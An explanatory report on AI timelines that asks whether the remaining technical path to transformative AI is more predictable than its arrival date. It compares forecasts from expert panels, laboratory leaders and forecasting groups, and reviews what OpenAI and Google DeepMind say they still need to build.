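# Is the path to transformative AI more predictable than its date?

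## What does the view claim, and what terms does it rest on?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effect on the world is comparable to the industrial revolution's. People have been forecasting it, or something close to it, since at least 1960, and their predicted dates differ by decades. The companies that build the largest AI systems publish part of their research and announce what they plan to build next. Some writers infer that anyone who reads this material can name most of the remaining work, even though nobody can say when it will be finished.

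That inference, "the view" for short, combines two claims: that we can work out from research and laboratory plans what still stands between present systems and transformative AI, and that we can't work out the completion date from them. Different people have stated different parts of the view, and a person can accept one part and reject another.

### The terms

The researcher Ajeya Cotra's detailed 2020 forecast, which Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) summarise in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, uses the industrial revolution as its yardstick. An AI would qualify if it did so much of the world's research that a century of technical progress fitted into a decade. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, instead defined the term as AI that replaces people in at least half of economically useful work, and said that the field had no agreed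 threshold.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive work. A single system could, for example, do the job of a bookkeeper, a translator or a programmer without anyone rebuilding it for each. Definitions differ here too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND that language models largely drafted under human direction, requires AGI to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. The "Exceptional AGI" of Shah and colleagues must match at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, so a system could meet the RAND definition and fall well short of this one. Under either definition, AGI describes what a system can do, whereas transformative AI describes what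 happens to the world once people use it. Sarma and colleagues attribute only part of the disagreement among forecasters to differing definitions, since people in the same organisation with the same data still reach very different conclusions.

A timeline is a forecast of when a stated milestone will arrive, and it is most useful when it gives probabilities for a range of dates. Cotra's 2020 timeline put the chance of transformative AI arriving at 15% by 2036 and 50% by 2052.

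The remaining terms concern computing power. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP its developers use to train it. Shah and colleagues cite a projection in which a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2030 would be 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's. This implies that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the two runs are four orders of magnitude apart.

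Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute that developers need for a fixed level of performance. Between 2012 and 2019, for example, the compute needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, an early image classifier, fell by a factor of 44. Effective compute combines this gain with the growth in training runs:

effective compute = training compute × gain from algorithmic progress since a base year

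Shah and colleagues report estimates that the training compute of the largest runs has grown about fourfold a year, and that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models has halved about every eight months, which is about a 2.8-fold efficiency gain per year. Together, these rates increase effective compute about elevenfold a year, or slightly more than one order of magnitude.

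A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size, its data and its training compute. In the simplest case the error L falls as a power of compute C:

L = k × C^(−a)

where k and a are constants that researchers estimate from smaller runs. If a were 0.05, every tenfold increase in compute would cut the error by about 11%, whatever the starting point. One much-cited study of 2020 found smooth curves of this kind across six orders of magnitude. The formula predicts error on text, and it takes further evidence to get from an error to a skill that anyone would pay for.

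### Four things one might know in advance

"Knowing the path" can mean several things, including knowing which components are needed and knowing the order of work. Engineers planning a railway tunnel through a mountain can list its components before anyone has surveyed the rock. They will need a bore, a lining, drainage, ventilation, track and signals. But they can't yet settle the order of work, because they may dig from the north end, from the south end, or outwards from a shaft in the middle, depending on ground they haven't seen.

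Even once the order is settled, they may not know how much input the job will take. Sound granite and wet, broken shale need very different amounts of concrete and labour per metre, and the crew may have to drill to find out which it has. Even a reliable figure for the input doesn't give them a date. If the tunnel needs 600,000 hours of labour, a crew that supplies 10,000 hours a month will take five years, and one that supplies 15,000 will take three years and four months. A strike or a bankrupt client can stop the work altogether.

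For AI, the components are the techniques or abilities that present systems lack. One candidate is continual learning, the ability to keep gaining lasting knowledge and skills while in use, after training. The order is what has to come first. For instance, developers might have to solve continual learning before AI can take over research, or AI systems that do research might be able to solve it for them. The input is effective compute, data and researchers' time, and the date depends on how fast people supply them. People can know one of these items without knowing the one before it. Forecasters who estimate how much computing power transformative AI would need often start from the human brain and have no list of components.

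The tunnel example is misleading in one respect. Engineers know what a tunnel requires because people have built tunnels before, but nobody has built a transformative AI. Any list of its missing components is therefore a conjecture, and nobody can confirm that the list is complete.

### A weak form and a strong form

The weak form of the view is that researchers have already published work on most of the missing components. The strong form is that laboratories will produce transformative AI if they build what they say they will build.

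Testing the weak form requires a dated list of components. If transformative AI arrives and historians find that most of the advances behind it had no published forerunner when the list was made, the weak form was wrong. Evidence against it could come sooner if researchers scaled up every published line of work, combined the results, and found their systems stuck on a failing that no paper describes. Both tests require the list to name its components narrowly enough for a reader to tell success from failure. "Better reasoning" is too broad, because almost any future advance would fit it.

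The word "most" in the weak form does a lot of work. Nine of ten components might be in the literature while the tenth, which nobody has thought of, holds up everything. The weak form would then be true and of little help to a forecaster. It also asks only that people study a component, and people can study a thing for a long time without knowing how to build it. Shah and colleagues supply a case. They recall that Cotra's 2020 forecast picked out meta-learning, the ability to learn how to learn, as an area where AI might lag well behind people for a long time. They add that current model designs give up some capacity for long step-by-step reasoning in exchange for training that runs efficiently in parallel. Reasoning powerful enough for a system to revise its own basic concepts while in use may therefore need what they call "significant architectural innovation". So this component has a name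 and a literature, and as of that paper it had no known design. (How far each missing advance is from a known method is a question of its own, which the laboratories' plans help to answer.)

The strong form would fail if a laboratory carried out its plan in full and the result fell short. It would also fail if the decisive component came from outside the laboratories' plans, but the weak form would survive if that component came from an old paper they had ignored. The strong form could also hold while the weak form fails. For example, a laboratory might plan to build an AI that does research and leave it to find the missing ideas. That plan could suffice even if nobody had published anything about those ideas.

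The view's claim about dates could also be refuted by a series of forecasts that named narrow ranges years ahead and came true more often than expected by chance.

### Google DeepMind's two assumptions

Shah and most of his co-authors work at Google DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory, and their paper sets out how it plans to prevent severe harm from AGI. To plan safety research, they had to state how they expect AGI to develop. Two of their five core assumptions, that the current paradigm will continue and that the timeline is uncertain, together come close to the weak form of the view.

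A paradigm is the basic method on which a generation of AI systems is built. Shah and colleagues describe a broad one, which uses larger amounts of computation and data, turns them into ability through learning and search, and becomes more efficient through algorithmic innovations. It includes large language models, the tools and software that let them act as agents, and AlphaGo, the Go-playing program that combined a neural network with search. Shah and colleagues give two examples of what would fall outside it: copying human minds into computers, and systems that make minimal use of learning.

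Two things could falsify the assumption, they write. Progress within the paradigm could hit a wall, or a new paradigm could displace it.

Shah and colleagues argue against the wall on the grounds that growth in compute, data and algorithmic efficiency drove past gains, that this growth can plausibly continue for about five years, to 2030, and that it will keep yielding better systems. The second claim relies on a 2024 analysis of four possible bottlenecks: electric power, chips, data, and the minimum time a signal needs to pass through a network. The analysis concluded that none of the four need prevent the 2 × 10^29 FLOP run in 2030. As a reason to pay for such a run, Shah and colleagues point to the potential reward, since labour earns over half of the world's income. They are more careful about the third claim, saying they would be surprised if more input stopped producing more ability,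 but that it could happen.

Shah and colleagues argue against expecting a new paradigm mainly because companies have invested heavily in equipment that suits current methods, and a generation of engineers has trained in them. As long as those methods keep producing good results, investors have less reason to back an untested rival. Shah and colleagues concede that the rapidly rising cost of training makes a cheaper alternative more attractive. They know of no alternative that is close to competitive, but admit that this is "not decisive", because paradigms have shifted often in the history of science.

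These arguments give decent support to the claim that laboratories will keep working in the present manner until about 2030, but much less to the claim that the missing components are known. Investment shows where people are looking, and the absence of a mature rival is no evidence about ideas that nobody has had. The definition is also broad enough that an unforeseen network design would count as a continuation of the current paradigm if it learned from large amounts of data on large computers. The assumption could therefore hold even if every detailed list of components turned out wrong. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their justification is partly practical, since nobody can plan safety work without some model of how AI will develop. They do not claim that any laboratory's plans suffice for AGI, and they would have to rethink their approach if a new paradigm took over.

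Shah and colleagues give two reasons for uncertainty about the timeline. The first is that existing forecasts vary widely. In 1970 the statistician I. J. Good projected an intelligent machine for 1993, give or take ten years. Cotra moved her median from 2052 to 2040 within two years. A 2021 estimate by Tom Davidson, which deliberately ignored how AI might be built, gave AGI an 8% chance by 2036. The second reason is the poor record of technology forecasting. Ernest Rutherford dismissed useful power from nuclear reactions as "moonshine" only days before Leo Szilard conceived of the neutron chain reaction. Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. A later study of 95 predictions about AI found that the experts contradicted one another, that their forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, and that a conspicuous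 number of predictions put AI 15 to 25 years away. Shah and colleagues conclude that many dates are plausible, including 2030, so they favour safety measures that a laboratory could apply at short notice.

Another of their assumptions separates inputs from dates more sharply than either of these. They expect no large jumps in ability as long as inputs such as compute and research effort rise gradually. They don't assume that ability will rise gradually over calendar time, because AI that speeds up research could make the inputs themselves grow much faster. In the tunnel analogy, they trust the estimate of progress per hour of labour but don't guess how many hours the crew will work each month. Sarma and colleagues draw a similar distinction. They think compute trends, capital investment and scaling laws have real predictive value in the near term, and they advise governments to prepare for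 a range of dates rather than a single one.

### Foreseeing the end without the route

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), holds something close to the opposite view, that one can sometimes foresee an end state without knowing the route or the timing. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) makes this argument through an imaginary conversation set in 1988 between the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expects strong AI around 2010, and a character with Yudkowsky's own name and opinions. The character agrees that AGI will come at some point, because people keep working on the problem, they make slow progress, and human brains prove that a solution exists. He can predict this without knowing the design, the maker or the method. He considers the outcome likely but not logically necessary.

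He thinks the date is harder to predict because it depends on several causes at once, and ignorance of any one of them can ruin the forecast. He raises this objection against dates derived from computing power. His examples are nuclear weapons and powered flight. People foresaw both, but did not foresee that they would arrive in 1945 and 1903. Some said they were fifty years away when they were two years away, and others had said they were imminent decades too soon.

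Yudkowsky's older essay *Belief in Intelligence* makes the same point with chess. He cannot predict the moves of Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, but his belief in Kasparov's skill lets him expect Kasparov to beat a weaker player. A reader objected in the LessWrong forum thread *seq rerun belief in intelligence* that a coin behaves the same way. Nobody can predict a single toss, yet in 10,000 tosses of a fair coin the share of heads will be within one percentage point of half about 95% of the time. The objection is a good point about intelligence, since reaching a predictable result through unpredictable steps is not a sign of a mind at work. For forecasting, the coin is another case in which the outcome is easier to predict than the steps.

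More such cases appear in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president. Its introduction separates "hard calls" from "easy calls". Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* quotes two of its easy calls: a lottery ticket will almost certainly lose whatever numbers its buyer picks, and an ice cube in hot water will melt although nobody can track its molecules. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the book goes on to make the easy call that people will by default lose control of superhuman AI. That claim concerns what follows superhuman AI, and it needs arguments beyond those for expecting AGI to arrive at all.

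In the coin, ice cube and chess examples, a well-tested regularity brings many different routes to the same end. The regularities are the statistics of large numbers, the physics of heat, and a long record of chess results. AGI has no such regularity behind it, only one existence proof, the brain, and the expectation that people will keep trying. This is strong evidence that AGI is possible and somewhat weaker evidence that anyone will build it. A predictable end can also have a predictable route. An astronomer who knows an asteroid's orbit well enough to forecast a collision can also say where the asteroid will be next month. Whether AI resembles the asteroid or the ice cube depends on how well researchers understand the mechanism that produces ability, and the view holds only if they understand it fairly well.

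Yudkowsky has been confident about the outcome but has given very wide ranges for the date. In a 2009 conversation that MIRI has reproduced, he called it "pretty obvious" that people would build an AI able to improve itself at some point in one to ten decades. MIRI still doesn't calculate a date, and its page *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?* describes the year as a guess that no sophisticated formal method can supply. Shah and colleagues say something close to this about dates, but they and MIRI disagree about the components. MIRI expects the gap between current systems and superhuman ones to stay unclear even as particular challenges are solved, so a laboratory could cross items off its list without learning how many were left. Yet MIRI guesses that some combination of algorithmic progress and more hardware will close the gap, and both fall within Google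 DeepMind's broad definition of the current paradigm. The two organisations therefore expect much the same route at that level of detail, but they disagree about whether anyone can describe it more closely.

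## When do forecasters expect transformative AI, and why do they disagree?

Forecasts in circulation at the end of 2026 range from 2027 to 2116. Few concern transformative AI in the strict sense. Most forecasters predict when AI will reach a certain level of ability, usually some version of AGI, and leave open how fast the world would change afterwards.

Some of the later dates come from a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and superforecasters (people with an unusually good forecasting record). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a system on sale that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.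 The median expert thought it 80% likely that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047 on the same assumption.

The 2050 estimate assumes that AGI arrives this century. Factoring in the 80% chance that it does gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), and a 50% chance only in the late 2050s. These figures are rough, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

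The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, expects transformative AI much sooner. In November 2026, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. This is the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The forecast for 2027 assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown.

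Laboratory leaders give dates nearer to these than to the panel's. In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, told *The Wall Street Journal Magazine* that he expected AGI within two to three years, or 2028 to 2029 according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with him, was still "comfortable" in September with a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, forecast AI better than almost all humans at almost all tasks within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026).

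| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast made | Date | Condition reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | AI researchers that a company would prefer to the best human team | November 2026 | Probably 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | AI that can automate all white-collar work | November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 | As above |
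| Dario Amodei, in The Free Press Journal | AI better than almost all humans at almost all tasks | January 2025 | 2027 to early 2028 | – |
| Shane Legg, in CNA | "Minimal AGI", able to do the cognitive tasks most people do | September 2026 | 50% by 2028 | – |
| Demis Hassabis, in Tom's Guide | AGI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | October 2026 | 2028 or 2029 | – |
| Users of the forecasting site Metaculus, in Sarma and colleagues | "Weak" and "strong" AGI | By early 2026 | Around 2030 | – |
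| AI Impacts survey of AI researchers, in Sarma and colleagues | Machines that outperform people at every task | 2023 | Median 2047 | – |
| AI Impacts survey of AI researchers, in Sarma and colleagues | Full automation of labour | 2023 | Median 2116 | – |
| Superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in all non-physical occupations | April–May 2026 | Median 2047 | Panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists (80% likely) |
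| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute | As above | April–May 2026 | Median 2050 | As above |

### How the dates moved

Over about five years, most forecasts shifted from the middle of the century towards the near term. In 2022 the AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts gave a median of 2060 for machines that outperform people at every task, and a year later the median was 2047. Their median for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. On Metaculus the expected wait shrank from about fifty years to about five, and Cotra also moved her median earlier. Sarma and colleagues think that such agreement between separate methods strengthens the evidence. But forecasters read one another's work, so the methods are less independent than they look.

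Forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel have changed less. In summer 2025, and again nine months later, the Institute asked panel members to forecast AI's impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which electricity is at Level 8 and agriculture at Level 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

Some people have also moved to later dates, and Hassabis is the clearest case. In May 2023 he thought human-level AI might be only a few years off (Bove, 2023, *CEO of Google’s DeepMind says we could be ‘just a few years’*). In January 2025 he said three to five years, which meant 2028 to 2030 (Kantrowitz, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*). By December he was saying five to ten years. He repeated that figure at Davos in January 2026, then told a Stanford audience a few months later that AGI might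 come in "2030 plus or minus a year". In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), who expects no AGI this decade, compared the last two statements and sided with the longer estimate. In October Hassabis moved again, to 2028 or 2029. Outlets disagree about some of these changes, and The Free Press Journal calls the exact trajectory disputed, but on these figures the early end of his range moved two or three years later and then back again.

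Hassabis's definition barely changed, so it doesn't explain the swing. In both Januaries he required every human cognitive ability, including the ability to invent a theory like general relativity, and his October definition was much the same. Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) attributed the May forecast to his growing confidence in the industry's technical approach, so he was changing the date because of a belief about the path. He has also acknowledged that some of his urgent language was meant to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously, which is a reason not to read each date as a plain estimate. His account of what AI lacked changed much less. In January 2025 he named reasoning, planning, long-term memory and consistency, and in April 2026 he named reasoning, memory, consistency and continual learning. This is one person's list, and a broad one, but it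 fits the view better than his dates do.

Legg's date has hardly moved. He already expected AGI around 2028 in his interview with Patel, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, where he defined it as a machine that can do the sorts of cognitive things people typically do. He now calls roughly that level "minimal AGI". He has mostly renamed the standard, though anyone who compares only the names will think he has lowered it.

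The AI Futures Project has gone back and forth too. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. A note added later said that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later, as happens when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. By the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median was late 2029 for an "automated coder", a system that a company would keep even if that meant laying off all its software engineers. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought his median forward to mid-2028. Weeks earlier, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had put measured progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In November, Lifland's median for the superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027.

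### What the definitions explain

The AI Impacts survey offers the best evidence of how much definitions matter, because people from the same population answered under different definitions. The medians for machines that outperform people at every task and for the full automation of labour are 69 years apart. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to deployment, which they say only full automation requires. Deployment can hardly explain all of it, because something would have to keep machines out of some occupations for seven decades after they could do every task better than people. Wording probably explains part of the gap, since Sarma and colleagues also report that framing the same definition differently can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years.

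Building a system is still different from using it. In a 2024 talk reported in ITPro Today's *DeepMind Co-founder* (2024), Legg gave even odds of AGI by 2028 but called its practical deployment "decades away", because costs had to fall and robotics had to mature. This report defines transformative AI by its effects, so the deployment date may be the relevant one. Legg also separates minimal AGI from full AGI, which would cover exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories. He expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*.

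AI could also transform the world without meeting a strict definition of AGI. The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave AI, on average, a 35% chance of reaching at least the level of agriculture on Silver's scale by 2040. Their median answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The comparison mixes an average with medians, but it suggests that some of these experts expect an enormous impact from systems that don't meet the Institute's definition of AGI.

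None of this explains the widest disagreement among the 2026 forecasts. The AI Futures Project's white-collar milestone requires AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is harder than the Institute's milestone of beating a 90th-percentile professional. Yet the Project gives its milestone a 35–65% chance before 2028, while the Institute's median expert gives the easier one only a 25% chance by 2039, even assuming that it arrives this century. The Institute's question also limits cost and requires a majority of the panel to agree that AGI exists. These requirements might add a few years, but a gap this large must have other causes.

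### Methods and evidence

Survey respondents each combine whatever they know, so a survey has no single method. The AI Futures Project instead extends measured trends, and its November update used several. A straight-line extension of AI systems' "research taste", their skill at choosing what to try, gave the second half of 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher. An exponential extension of staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. The Project's full model, which includes the effect of automation on further progress, gave a median as early as February 2027. The choice of trend therefore moved the date by about a year and a half. Whether a forecaster trusts the trends at all matters far more, since the panel's medians are about twenty years later.

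Trend methods also depend on judgement. One of the Project's main inputs has been the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model can complete at a stated success rate. In April Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, because a new model had impressed him. He estimated that horizons double every four months, so that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. By August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) were calling the method's weaknesses "huge" in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, because nobody knew what horizon would be enough, or whether any finite horizon would be. They added estimates based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers.

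Forecasters who start from computing power usually give dates between those of the two camps. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* describes a model by the research organisation Epoch AI that gave a median of 2036 for transformative AI and a 70% chance of it by 2050. These figures came from default inputs that extend historical trends, and Epoch's staff did not present them as their overall opinion.

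New evidence can change forecasts quickly when people agree on what it means. The Project changed its forecast in November after METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Three months earlier, even the Project's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a large AI-driven speed-up by that date. Lifland and colleagues conclude that their model was wrong somewhere, but could not find where.

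Others read the same news differently. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is a little under 50%, and suspects that people who sharply changed their forecasts in November had ignored months of similar statements from the laboratories. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, points to records of how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80% success rate, the length of real tasks that AI completed inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than it would have on METR's trend. Naam argues that benchmarks overstate AI's abilities because they favour tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong. His data concern research work itself and are a good reason to distrust a simple extension of benchmark scores. They are weaker evidence about METR's estimate of Anthropic's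 overall pace, because Anthropic has not published comparable records.

Timing accounts for a little of the gap, since the panel answered six months before the Project's update. The panel's short-range forecasts already looked too slow. In April 2026 the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. A reader would have done well to expect events that the leaders promised in six months to take six to eighteen. This evidence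 counts against the panel's caution in forecasts a year or two ahead. It can't settle the dates for AGI, because no AGI forecast has yet come due, and a forecaster who is right about next year's models can still be wrong about the last obstacle to AGI.

A single median also doesn't show how unsure each forecaster is. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that disagreement between experts accounted for only about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts. The other half came from each expert's own uncertainty, so much of the spread would remain even if they all gave the same median.

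### Ten requirements and a late date

A forecaster can list the steps that remain before transformative AI and still doubt that it will arrive soon. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders made such a list in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023). They wrote it for an essay contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%. The contest asked about AI that could do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took to include physical work and deployment at scale. They divided this goal into ten requirements, estimated the probability of meeting each one if the earlier ones had been met, and multiplied the probabilities.

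| Requirement by 2043 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People invent algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| They invent cheap, capable robots and produce them at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| They massively expand production of chips and power | 46% | 1.1% |
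| Human regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| Wars do not derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions do not | 95% | 0.40% |

The third requirement lowers the total most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second, that computers were about five orders of magnitude less cost-efficient than the brain, and that hardware would improve by at most about two orders of magnitude within 15 years. On those figures, AGI becomes affordable only if it needs roughly a thousandth of the brain's computation. They considered that possible because they thought the true requirement could easily be four orders of magnitude above or below the brain's. If they had given this step a probability of 80%, the final probability would have been 2%.

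They raise the obvious objection themselves, that multiplying almost any ten probabilities gives a small number. The ten would have to average about 79% for the product to reach 10%, and theirs average about 58% (both are geometric means). The multiplication is sound if each probability takes account of the earlier successes. The danger is that the steps are correlated and people judge each one nearly on its own.

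An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AGI is an easy problem, with each of ten steps 95% likely to succeed, and an 80% chance that it is hard, with each step 48% likely to succeed. A forecaster who looked at any step alone would give it about a 57% chance, and multiplying ten of these together gives 0.4%, the same as the figure in the essay. The true chance that all ten succeed is 12%, almost all of it from the easy case. A forecaster who correctly conditioned each step on the earlier successes would also get 12%, because each success is evidence that the problem is easy. After three successes, the fourth step has a 79% chance, and after nine, the tenth has about 95%.

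Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that they did condition their estimates. For example, they assumed that a world on course for AGI would build chip factories and power stations much faster than today's world does. They add that some correlations are negative, since a country close to AGI might provoke a war or frighten its own government into regulating. That is a fair point about the last five requirements, but those reduce the total only by a factor of about 2.7. The first five bring it down to 1.1%, and they are the most likely to share a cause. People who had invented algorithms for AGI would probably have learned a good deal about making it learn quickly, and might have AGI's help with robots and chips. The essay's figure is therefore probably too low, though nobody can say by how much without a better account of how the technical steps depend on one another.

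Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI when he co-wrote the essay, so working at an AI lab does not guarantee that someone expects transformative AI soon. For the view that the path is more predictable than the date, the contents of the essay's list matter more than the total. Five of the ten requirements are that some disruption does not happen, which no research plan could ensure. For the first requirement, inventing the algorithms, the essay says "No one knows how to do it" where a list of missing components would go.

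## What do AI laboratories say they still have to build?

Since Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote that nobody knew how to invent the algorithms for AGI, the leading laboratories have said more about what they still need. In some statements they name a goal, such as an AI that can do research. In others they name an ability that models lack, and in a few they name a method for building that ability. A laboratory can announce a goal without knowing how to reach it, so a goal reveals much less about the remaining work than a method does.

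### OpenAI's automated researcher

The Information reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave two target dates on a livestream in October 2025. OpenAI expected to have systems that could do intern-level AI research by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028. By spring 2026 the company was calling a fully automated researcher its "North Star", according to *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026). Pachocki imagined "a whole research lab in a data center", with many AI agents working together for long periods.

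On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first target. It defined a research intern as a system that people direct and that can complete clearly specified pieces of research, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The target is considerably easier to meet when people can direct the work. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) compares the system to a layer of workers around the human researchers, who still decide what needs doing. OpenAI met the target as it had defined it, but someone who expected an intern to finish a week's assignment alone could reasonably disagree.

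OpenAI's reports also suggest what separates the intern from the researcher. People still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide what to scale up. A second report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), followed in November and called people "central to AI development". Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that the researchers who did the initial training of GPT-6 Astra credited people with every core idea behind it. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some of them said they worked out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Some staff said the agents still lacked research taste. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) also reports weaknesses in experiment planning, software quality and the reliability of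 results.

OpenAI's plan therefore includes a goal and some of the abilities needed to reach it, but only an outline of the method. Heaven reports that the project combines existing work on reasoning models, agents and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. None of these is a known way to give a model taste. OpenAI also says it does not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. It has promised to slow down or stop if it cannot make its systems safe enough.

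This plan leaves the missing ideas for the automated researcher to find, so it could make the strong form of the view true while the weak form is false. The target date for the researcher is March 2028. Any date for transformative AI would have to be later, to allow for the time the researcher then needs.

### Google DeepMind's missing abilities

Demis Hassabis has described what is missing in more detail than OpenAI has. He managed Google DeepMind day to day until August 2026, when he became its chair and the chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, according to Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026). In April 2026, an interviewer in Y Combinator's *Demis Hassabis* asked him how much of AGI's final design the field already had. He was fairly sure that the design would include three existing components: training on huge amounts of data,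 further training on human feedback, and step-by-step reasoning. He listed continual learning, long-term reasoning, some aspects of memory, and consistency as unsolved.

Hassabis did not know whether existing techniques could supply these abilities with incremental improvements, or whether one or two big ideas were still missing. He put the odds at about 50–50, and doubted that more than two were missing. Google DeepMind works on both possibilities. (Whether continual learning needs a new paradigm is a separate dispute.)

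One of the gaps Hassabis describes is memory. A language model can consult only a limited amount of material at once, called its context window. He compared this to human working memory, which holds about seven digits, while a model's window holds a million or more tokens, the small pieces into which it divides text or video. Developers store everything in the window, including things that are unimportant or wrong. He said that a million tokens covers only about 20 minutes of live video, and that a model with a larger window would still have to do the work of finding the right item. He told Big Technology that a better system would store only what matters, as the brain does.

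Hassabis also suggested that a method might come from the way the brain replays important episodes during sleep and works them into what it already knows. DeepMind borrowed this idea in 2013 for a program that learned to play Atari games. The laboratory is now re-examining other techniques from its game-playing systems, such as the search that AlphaGo used to look ahead. These old ideas support the weak form of the view, because they are published forerunners of some of the missing abilities, but they don't show that anyone knows how to make replay work for a large language model used by millions of people.

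He was less sure what creativity would require. AlphaGo made a famous move that no expert expected, but Hassabis would like a system that could invent Go itself from a short description, such as "a beautiful game that takes five minutes to learn and many lifetimes to master". He thought today's systems could not do this and that something was probably missing, but added that perhaps nothing was missing and a sufficiently creative person could already get such a result from them. His uncertainty makes it hard to draw up a complete list of what remains to be built.

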